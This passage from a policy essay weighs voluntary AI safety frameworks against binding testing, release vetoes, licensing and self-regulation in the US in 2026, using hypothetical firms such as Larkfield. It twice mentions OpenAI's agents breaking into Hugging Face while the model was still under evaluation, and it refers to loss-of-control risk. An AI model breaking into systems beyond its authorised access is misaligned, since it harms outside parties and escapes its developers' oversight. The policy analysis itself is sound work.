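The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description seems more accurate, since on September 29 the companies had agreed to have auditors but had no deadline for hiring them.

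### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks as members. None of the four leaders comes from NIST, CISA or their parent departments.

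Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on October 15. That began a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account described by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

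Two of the Force's projects directly concern assurance. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system that AI companies will use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

Michael's system could fill a gap in the reporting rules that CISA is preparing, which would not require developers to report anything until someone suffers an attack. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But without a new rule, they would need existing law or political pressure to punish a company that stayed silent.

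On December 3 the Force's leaders and company executives set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists all six signatories at the meeting, with SpaceX attending for xAI, which it now owns. The deadline makes the third layer easier to check, because each company should have an auditor by January, but it gives little indication of how good the audits will be.

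The accord also encourages companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects this to lead to a self-regulatory organisation, through which an industry sets rules for its own members. He thinks Clayton will probably give the six companies implicit permission to create one. The organisation would write safety specifications and incident-response standards. The Force would offer voluntary guidance and consider whether the government needs new powers to oversee the organisation.

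This is a forecast, not an announced plan, but Clayton's career makes it more plausible. He once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokers. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, an advantage that an AI body would lack at first.

Nguyen himself doubts that anyone would trust six companies to define safety and judge their own work. He wants the body to admit government laboratories, public-interest groups and companies that use AI in finance and health care. He also wants an expert organisation to tell the body what the national security agencies think it should measure. His examples are Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, not CAISI.

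Such a body could also change NIST's role. If the largest developers wrote their own specifications, NIST might advise on those, much as it advises on the tests under section 3.

### Who does what

The table sets the tests side by side, using what officials and reporters have made public by December 2026.

| Test | Who sets it | Who runs it | Who sees the results | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
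| Classified cyber benchmarking under EO 14409 | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting NIST and the White House | Not specified in the order | The agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The NSA's director, by designating the model |
| Review of up to 30 days under the August framework | The same three agencies, with developers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Not disclosed | The developer, which decides on release; the government, which helps choose trusted partners |
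| CAISI's tests of closed models | CAISI, by agreement with the developer | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | The developer and the government; rarely the public | The developer |
| CAISI's tests of open-weight models | CAISI | CAISI, sometimes with UK AISI | Everyone, when CAISI publishes | Users and buyers; the developer, in later versions |
| Internal controls under the accord | The company | The company's engineers, with a second internal team checking them | The board committee | The company |
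| Outside audit under the accord | The company and its auditor | The auditor | The board committee | The board committee |

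## The case for voluntary frameworks through existing agencies

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a federal AI law, in the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It advised Congress to work through "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards, and not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The American National Standards Institute, a private organisation that coordinates standards-writing in the United States, highlighted this advice in *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). The institute has an interest in the advice because its members write many such standards.

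The advice combines two ideas, that NIST, CISA and the regulators of medicine, finance and transport should do the work instead of a new AI agency, and that companies should follow good practice voluntarily. It's possible to accept the first idea and reject the second. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, is an existing agency with rules that drug makers must follow. Even the White House has asked Congress to require age checks and measures to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm on AI services that minors are likely to use.

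For the most powerful models, though, the administration prefers persuasion. On September 29, 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). When reporters asked President Trump that day why anyone should trust tech leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had a better reason, which doesn't depend on anyone's character: "Safety is how trust is earned" (quoted in Basu). A company that sells unsafe products should lose customers.

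### The expertise is already there

The government "already has the infrastructure" to work with AI companies on safety, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, which cites NIST's guidelines and CAISI's agreements with developers. CAISI has experienced testers, and the TRAINS taskforce gives it access to weapons experts in other agencies. Few people have these skills, so a new agency would probably hire many of its testers from CAISI. That might leave the country with two weak teams instead of one good one for a year or two.

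But measuring risk is different from deciding how much of it is acceptable. NIST can help Aldergate work out how often its triage assistant under-rates urgent patients, but it has deliberately never said what error rate is acceptable, as a regulator would have to. Supporters can reply that sector regulators routinely make such decisions. The FDA, for example, has already authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI.

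That reply is reasonable if the agencies have enough staff and money, which critics doubt, but it doesn't support keeping the frameworks voluntary. NIST's expertise is just as useful to a body that issues orders, as its compulsory security standards for federal agencies show. The argument about expertise could also support Senator Mark Warner's bill for enforceable AI standards, which would put its new safety board inside the Commerce Department, where NIST already is.

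### Harms depend on how people use AI

The same language model might summarise patients' notes at a hospital, screen loan applications at a bank and sort maintenance reports for an airline. If it makes up a sentence, the result could be a wrong dose, an unlawful loan refusal or a missed crack in a wing. The people who understand these harms work for different regulators, and a single AI agency would have to build expertise in all three fields.

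This argument has supporters in both parties. A House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats endorsed regulation by sector in December 2024. By September 2025 the White House was backing a "use-case and sector-specific" framework, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Under the AI Action Plan, NIST was already meant to lead separate efforts on AI standards in areas such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. The SANDBOX Act, a bill from Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, would also work through existing agencies. An AI company could ask the relevant agency to modify or waive a rule that impedes its work.

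The argument is much weaker for harms that happen before anyone puts a model to a particular use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was still evaluating the model. The model wasn't being used in a sector such as medicine or lending, so it's hard to say which sector regulator should have been overseeing it.

The White House has a partial answer. Its advice about existing regulators concerns "sector-specific AI applications". For frontier models, it asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what the models can do, and that they consult developers in planning for any concerns. The NSA-led tests fit this description, though an agency that understands a danger doesn't necessarily have the power to act on it.

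The White House also says that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development crosses state lines and affects national security. If Congress followed all this advice, sector regulators would handle applications, states would have to leave development alone, and no new federal body could make rules for it. A developer training a frontier model would then have no standing rule-maker. Supporters who think voluntary testing is enough to fill that gap need another argument, because the point about hospitals and banks doesn't cover training.

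### Guidelines can change faster than rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "soft law", meaning voluntary guidelines and standards, partly because technology changes faster than legislation. The recent federal record gives his argument some support. CISA's incident-reporting rule was still not in force more than four years after Congress called for it, whereas NIST finished its generative AI profile nine months after President Biden asked for it.

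A rule can also go out of date without anyone noticing. When a federal agency writes an outside standard into a regulation, it has to name a particular edition. If the standard's publisher later fixes a mistake, companies must keep following the old edition until the agency amends the regulation. For AI this could happen quickly. In ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026), David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, says the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". Robinson was arguing for binding law, and in the same interview he called the White House accord "no substitute for hard law". But his observation is also a good reason not to put a testing method into a regulation.

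NIST doesn't always use the freedom to move fast. It took four years to publish the first update to its Cybersecurity Framework and almost six more for version 2.0. It released the draft of the second AI RMF nearly four years after the first edition. But CISA issued its binding directive on patching eight days after Trump's order, because directives to federal agencies don't have to go through the same process as rules for companies. So speed depends on the procedure at least as much as on whether the result is binding.

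Thierer's side could answer that the slow procedure protects companies against careless or arbitrary rules. An agency that wants to bind private companies normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend its reasoning in court. Congress could cut those steps, but companies would then lose that protection. It may be safer to move fast with a voluntary framework, which carries no penalties.

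It would be a mistake, however, to treat the choice as all or nothing.

Congress could require every developer of a frontier model to test for dangerous capabilities and leave the methods to guidelines that NIST updates. The need for speed is a strong reason to keep technical details out of the law, but it gives little support for leaving testing voluntary.

### Companies may be more open with an agency that can't punish them

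A company has less to fear from reporting an embarrassing flaw to a non-regulatory agency than to a regulator. Congress accepted this reasoning in 2014, when it barred regulators from using what companies tell NIST for its work on infrastructure cybersecurity. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the AI Action Plan recommended a centre for sharing information about AI threats, which the Department of Homeland Security would lead with CAISI and the national cyber director. Developers have already lent CAISI unreleased models with their safeguards removed, and they would probably be more reluctant to do so if it could fine them for the results.

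Aviation is probably the best example. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend a pilot's licence, but it usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days.

This example supports only half of the argument. Pilots have a motive to report to NASA because another agency can punish them. The example supports separating the agency that collects reports of mistakes from the agency that enforces rules, and a country needs both agencies to do that. AI developers could likewise talk freely to CAISI while a separate regulator enforced a duty to test.

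It's also unclear how safe developers should feel now. CAISI can't punish them, but it belongs to an administration that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies joining the voluntary scheme might face "more probing questions" about their models' design, training data and safety tests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy listed confidentiality and liability among the issues the June order left open. Congress could settle some of this, but only by passing a new law to extend the 2014 protection to AI testing.

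Developers that share information openly with the government may also keep it from everyone else. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that CAISI's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model gains little from what developers tell the government if it never learns what they said.

### A new agency could protect the largest companies

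The AI Action Plan says that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Vance had similarly warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to CIO Dive. He also suggested asking who benefits when a huge incumbent requests safety rules.

Vance returned to the subject on September 14, 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown. He said it was "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and compared it to a Trojan horse, as quoted in IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He didn't name the companies or explain what they hoped to gain.

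Licensing can favour large companies over small ones. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in tests and lawyers. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, could easily afford it. A start-up with $10 million in the bank would spend half its money before it had a customer. Large companies can also spend years befriending a regulator, offering its staff jobs and helping to write its rules. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

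Brundage, who led the work on frontier AI auditing, answered Vance's Paris speech in *Emergency blog post*. He agreed that people should watch for regulatory capture. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it would profit from the remedy, and he pointed out that company leaders kept raising catastrophic risks when they had little to gain from it under this administration. An international scientific report, apparently well protected from industry influence, had also reached worrying conclusions.

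A second problem is that voluntary schemes can favour incumbents too. The White House accord leaves six very large companies to set standards together, while smaller developers with open-weight models were unsure whether the August framework was open to them. If capture means that an industry writes its own rules, self-regulation is a form of it. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits.

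Supporters of voluntary frameworks reply that a start-up can ignore a standard its rivals wrote, unlike a licensing requirement. That difference matters, at least until large customers or insurers begin to insist on the standard.

Someone who distrusts powerful agencies doesn't have to favor voluntary frameworks, either, and could decide to rely more on the courts. When Cruz blocked Warner's bill on September 29, he objected that it gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He was also working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

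### Voluntary work can start without Congress

Trump's officials finished the testing framework two months after he signed EO 14409, without a vote in any congressional committee. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of a broader federal approach that relies on voluntary tests, industry partnerships and agencies' existing powers. Using existing powers is a practical advantage because Congress may not act for years. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised after the September lunch to "keep steady hands at the wheel", but didn't commit to legislation.

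But a later president can undo such work, as Trump did with Biden's main executive order on AI. An order also can't provide new money or override state laws. The White House wants Congress to override them, and CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the March recommendations, unlike the Action Plan, explicitly call for legislation.

People who favour limited government have another reason to hesitate, because officials who act without a new statute also act without the limits that Congress might have written into one. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes EO 14409 as "formally voluntary" but says it went beyond any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry.

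The table separates the two conclusions that these arguments are supposed to support.

| Argument | Does it favour existing agencies over a new one? | Does it favour voluntary practice over binding duties? |
|---|---|---|
| The expertise is already there | Yes | No |
| Harms depend on use | Yes, for applications; hardly at all for training | No, since sector regulators can issue binding rules |
| Guidelines change faster | Only slightly | Yes for testing methods; weakly for the duty to test |
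| Companies share more without the threat of punishment | Yes, for keeping CAISI as a tester | Only for the body that receives the information |
| A new agency could slow development and favour incumbents | Yes | Partly, since an existing regulator's rules could do the same |
| No new statute is necessary | Yes | Yes, while the work needs no new powers or money |

Most of the arguments are stronger in the middle column than in the last one. A senator could agree with the first two rows and still ask Congress to let the FDA require tests that NIST designs. Senator Thom Tillis has suggested something in between. He wants the industry to work out which "self-imposed" rules it would accept, perhaps with a certificate like those for quality management.

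### Should Congress write CAISI into law?

People who want CAISI to remain voluntary disagree about whether it needs a statute of its own. A statute can establish an agency permanently without giving it any power to punish, as NIST's does.

In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit groups asked Congress to make the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, permanent. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, led the effort with Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. A Senate bill from that year, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have made the institute permanent. The first title of its successor, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), covers "voluntary" standards, metrics, evaluation tools and testbeds.

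Representative Jay Obernolte's draft bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), covers many more subjects, from labour statistics to forecasting prizes. The Congressional Research Service says the bill would also set out frameworks for transparency and assessment, and for security testing of frontier models. The draft is dated June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed EO 14409.

The administration has so far run CAISI without a statute, which lets the commerce secretary change the centre's tasks quickly. That is useful when models change every few weeks. But developers deciding whether to share their secrets with CAISI, and scientists deciding whether to work there, might reasonably want to know that it will exist in three years.

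A short statute could name the centre, give it a budget and protect the information it receives, without requiring any company to take part. That would remove the main weakness of relying on executive orders. Opponents of regulation could still reasonably worry that a later Congress would find it easier to add enforcement powers to a permanent centre than to create one from scratch. But the same concern applies to NIST, and Congress has not given it such powers since founding it in 1901.

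### The Cybersecurity Framework as a model

Supporters often point to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as proof that the voluntary approach can work. It began with a 2012 Senate bill that would have set security requirements for critical infrastructure. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected, and the bill failed even after its sponsors made the standards voluntary. In February 2013 President Obama signed an executive order telling NIST to produce a voluntary framework within a year. NIST held workshops around the country and met the deadline, publishing version 1.0 on February 12, 2014. Congress wrote NIST's role into law that December.

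NIST designed the framework to organise existing advice rather than replace it. Version 1.0 had all of today's six functions except Govern. NIST divided these five into 98 specific outcomes and listed, beside each, the parts of established standards that explained how to achieve it. An organisation describes its present security in a "current profile" and its goal in a "target profile", then works on the difference. Aldergate might find that it backs up its records every night but has never tried to restore them. Its target could be a successful test restore every three months, which would give the computer team something specific to ask the hospital's managers to fund.

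The framework also has four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", that describe how thoroughly an organisation manages cyber risk. NIST doesn't require anyone to reach the top tier, so a small water company and a large bank can use the same document. The shared terms help when one has to explain its security to the other. Many organisations adopted the framework, though that doesn't mean they all use it well.

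The AI RMF borrows much of this design, but in 2014 NIST could refer readers to security standards that engineers had used for years. AI has far fewer such standards, and experts still disagree about how to measure many of the risks. It's much harder for a developer to check that a model will never help someone make a weapon than for a hospital to check that its backups work.

Companies also have more incentive to fix their own security than to prevent harm to others. A company that neglects its security often suffers from the attack itself, so free advice may be all it needs, but when a developer releases a dangerous model, most of the harm may fall on strangers. Huang's point about earning trust works best when the people at risk are also the customers, and victims of a cyberattack or a chemical weapon are usually not the developer's customers.

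AI safety also depends more on every company taking part than water security does. If 70% of water companies improve their security, most people who drink the water are safer. But if four of the five leading AI developers test their models carefully, the fifth can still release a model that causes a disaster.

Even in cybersecurity, the government supplemented voluntary practice with requirements. Obama's order told agencies that already regulated infrastructure security to review whether their requirements were sufficient, and to propose changes if they weren't. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which was responsible for oil and gas pipelines, had published voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers, and the company shut down the main fuel line to the East Coast for several days. Within three weeks the TSA ordered pipeline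 operators to report cyber incidents to CISA, and in July it ordered them to adopt specific protections. The TSA issued both orders under powers it already had.

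## The case for binding duties or a new regulator

The TSA could turn its pipeline guidelines into orders within weeks because Congress had already given it power over pipelines. No federal agency has comparable power over AI developers. Making AI model testing compulsory would therefore require a new law, and its supporters would have to decide who would enforce it and whether the enforcer could block a model.

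Some of the companies that a binding AI law would cover now want one. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline of legislation on November 30, 2026, and that OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on how capable AI may become. That week, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said "there is no path forward without regulation".

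### Why testing may need to be compulsory

The usual argument starts from competition. Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". Suppose an AI company, Larkfield, and one rival each expect to sell $500 million worth of a new model in its first year. Thorough testing costs $10 million and takes six weeks. If only one company tests, the other reaches customers first and takes $100 million of its sales. Whatever the rival does, Larkfield is therefore $110 million better off skipping the tests. Its managers might be willing to give up $10 million to protect strangers, but not $110 million. If a law makes both companies test, neither gets a head start, and each pays only the $10 million.

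Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

Competition can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says that once a few had done so, other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices outsiders can see. A recruit can read a published safety policy but can't easily tell whether a company cut its last round of tests short. Amodei doesn't think this pressure is enough, because one careless company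 could endanger everyone even if all the others behaved well (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Rivals also can't simply agree to delay their products, since such a deal could break antitrust law.

Even without a rival, Larkfield might test too little, because most of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not its customers. Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes through carelessness, which gives it a reason to consider those people too. But if Larkfield is worth $2 billion and Tern contributes to a $50 billion disaster, the victims can recover at most about 4% of their losses from the company. Amodei wants to keep this liability in full, even for companies that comply with a new AI law, but he thinks liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with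 him about this, although he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

The voluntary scheme is also easy to abolish, since a later president could revoke EO 14409 as Trump revoked Biden's order. A statute would last longer, and it could protect developers as well as the public. In June 2026 the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models without any standing rules for releases. Amodei wants any power to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Someone who distrusts the government could prefer such a process to the present arrangement. But a statute needs officials to carry it out, and a president who disliked it could leave their posts empty.

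### Compulsory tests without a veto

OpenAI proposed the mildest of the four main designs in June 2026, in a framework called "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". Khan (2026) reproduces the text and criticises it provision by provision in a markup of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology.

Under OpenAI's framework, developers of the most capable models would have to let CAISI evaluate them before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would test the models' capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block a release. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

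If CAISI found that Tern gave amateurs real help with a nerve agent, Larkfield could still release the model the next day. The company would have to publish the finding and explain its response, and it could face lawsuits if Tern later contributed to an attack. Khan describes CAISI's role as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses). This would be better than the present, when CAISI rarely publishes what it finds in closed American models, because an insurer or a hospital could read the warning and avoid Tern.

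Disclosure is much less useful against the worst risks. Khan points out that a developer can publish a warning and still release the model, and that damages awarded afterwards don't undo a biological attack.

OpenAI would also set CAISI a deadline and let developers release their models without penalty if CAISI missed it. If five developers each released six models a year, and CAISI had two teams that each needed a month per model, the teams could test 24 of the 30 models. The other six would reach the public without a finished evaluation, and the shortfall would be worse if several companies launched in the same month. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of allowing release automatically. This seems clearly better, because companies would still know that the wait was limited but would benefit less from CAISI being overworked.

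OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, including California's SB 53, which is already in force. Khan warns that if Congress overrode them before CAISI's tests were ready, the country could lose working state rules and have nothing in their place. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying the override until the tests are in use.

### Power to stop training or release

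Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a stronger one. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would give the government the power to "block or deter" the release of any model with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. Khan compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. Companies that broke the rules would pay civil penalties based on their global annual revenue, with higher penalties for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

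Amodei's November outline covers training as well as release. Stanton reports that a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Outside evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, internal use or training.

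Under these rules, officials could forbid Tern's release after the bad result. They might also have acted months earlier if Larkfield's own risk assessment or an evaluator in its offices had shown that training was likely to lead to such a result. Power over internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer has it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Amodei also wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait. The delay would give evaluators time to find problems before they carried over to the next model. But the company would lose some of its best research help for two or three months, so some developers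 probably wouldn't wait voluntarily.

Officials could misuse a veto. An administration might block a company's model because its chief executive had criticised the president, and call the model a security risk. Published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make this harder, but they would also slow the government down when the risk was real. Such a law would probably also need a short-term emergency power, with review by a judge within days.

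### A licensing agency

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went much further than his company's 2026 framework. He told a Senate subcommittee that he would form a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published an outline for an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. To qualify, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit applicants.

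The two senators followed this in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would start with an existing department, requiring developers of the largest models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and give it the information it asked for. Any company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would later send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight.

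A licence differs from a veto mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. Under a government veto, Larkfield can then release Tern after the required tests, while under a licence it has to keep waiting for approval. The licence is safer when the agency is overworked, but it also lets a slow or timid agency keep a useful model off the market without having to justify a refusal.

Licensing makes most sense for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release. For most other models, it is harder to justify making every customer wait for approval. A new agency would also need time to hire staff and write rules.

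### Self-regulation with a government supervisor

Finance uses a different model, which resembles Vinh Nguyen's forecast for the AI industry. FINRA, a private organisation, writes rules for brokers, inspects their firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rule changes. A broker who thinks a punishment is unfair can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

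An AI version might require Larkfield to join before selling a frontier model. The body's own inspectors would check the tests on Tern and could fine Larkfield or suspend its membership if it had skipped them. A government agency would approve the body's safety rules and hear any appeal from Larkfield.

A body that AI companies fund and partly run could pay its inspectors better than a licensing agency could, because members' fees would cover their salaries. It could probably also change its technical rules faster. A licensing agency would depend on Congress for money, but the companies would not fund or partly run it.

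That conflict of interest has arisen in practice. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq market, many of whom had avoided competing on price. The episode also shows why the supervisor matters, because the SEC could investigate and force changes.

The problem would be worse in AI, where a handful of companies lead the field. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, few of which have much influence over it. In a body with six large members, every inspection would affect somebody's direct rival, and the members might treat each other leniently or act together against a newcomer. Seats for outsiders would help, but the body would still need a supervisor able to overrule it. The White House accord has created neither compulsory membership nor such a supervisor. Self-regulation on FINRA's model would therefore still require a regulator, and Congress would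 have to create one or assign the role to an existing agency.

### Stopping a model doesn't require a new agency

An agency can have strong or weak powers whether it is old or new, though people often argue about a new AI agency as if it were the same thing as strong regulation. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board is an independent agency that investigates plane crashes, but it can only recommend changes to airlines and their regulator.

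| | Can't stop a model | Can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing agency** | OpenAI's framework, with CAISI as the tester | Amodei's outline, if Congress gives the power to an existing agency |
| **New agency** | An AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board | The Hawley–Blumenthal outline of 2023 |

Amodei's outline, as Stanton describes it, doesn't depend on a new agency. Congress could assign testing to CAISI and the veto to another part of the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security already licenses exports and investigates violations, so it has some relevant experience. This division would also mean that CAISI doesn't have to punish companies while asking them to be open with it.

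The White House's advice against a new rulemaking body therefore applies to only one row of the table. Someone could accept it completely and still want the government to be able to stop Tern. The administration also dislikes strict requirements on companies, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and that objection applies to both rows.

### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

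President Trump's adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues, in remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family". He says the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The number of models matters as well as the size of the company. Suppose a full assessment of each model costs $500,000. A large developer with one new model would pay that once, while a small firm that adapts 40 models for 40 customers would pay $20 million, even if each model only did a low-risk task such as sorting invoices.

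Sacks has made a similar objection to a bill that he says Anthropic wrote and circulated in Congress. He thought some of its ideas reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected to its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used in training, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A common estimate is

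training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the learned numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^25 operations. If a rented chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the final training run costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and more will be able to as chips improve. Sacks is right that a fixed threshold at this level would gradually cover companies far from the frontier.

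But this is a reason to choose better criteria for who is covered, not to exempt the largest developers. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Congress could do something similar, update the computing threshold every year, and exempt small adaptations of a model that has already passed its tests.

The exemptions carry some risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. A capable open-weight model from a small company could be more dangerous than a well-protected one from Google. A sensible rule would therefore have to depend on what a model can do as well as who made it, so someone would have to test small models at least briefly.

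Not all critics of regulatory capture oppose regulation. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues from the right that big business doesn't need to capture rules it created. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it.

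Khan identifies a less obvious route to regulatory capture, through the design of measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements together with the companies it measures. Even a fair law from Congress could give those companies control if they helped decide which score counts as dangerous. But excluding them would probably produce worse tests, because CAISI needs their knowledge. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts check them and make the final decision itself.

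### Can a licence rest on today's tests?

A regulator that refuses Tern a licence has to say which standard Tern failed to meet. Khan finds that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. OpenAI's framework relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

When tests are as weak as Larkfield's small uplift study, the burden of proof would often decide the case. The study couldn't establish whether Tern gave amateurs a great deal of help or none, so the government would lose if the law made it prove that Tern was dangerous, and Larkfield would lose if it had to prove that Tern was safe.

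Supporters of licensing can answer that regulators don't need a single pass mark. The FDA doesn't have one for drugs, and its experts weigh each drug's benefits against its harms. But those experts can rely on decades of experience with clinical trials, and a drug doesn't change after approval. An AI regulator would have to use much more judgement, which would leave more room for lobbying and mistakes.

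Some duties need little measurement. Congress wouldn't have to decide how to measure loss-of-control risk before requiring developers to secure their model weights and protect employees who report dangers. Khan thinks published safety frameworks and reports are the easiest part of OpenAI's plan to set up, because companies and states already have templates. The law would still have to define a reportable incident. CISA's long struggle with its incident-reporting rule suggests that settling the definition could take years if Congress leaves it vague.

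A veto also requires less precise testing than a licence for every model. Officials may recognise a model that reliably guides amateurs through making a pathogen even if they cannot rank 30 ordinary models by risk. The shortage of good tests is therefore a strong argument against licensing all frontier models now, but a weaker one against an emergency power to stop the most dangerous. Waiting for perfect tests would leave the government without that power.

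### The bills in Congress

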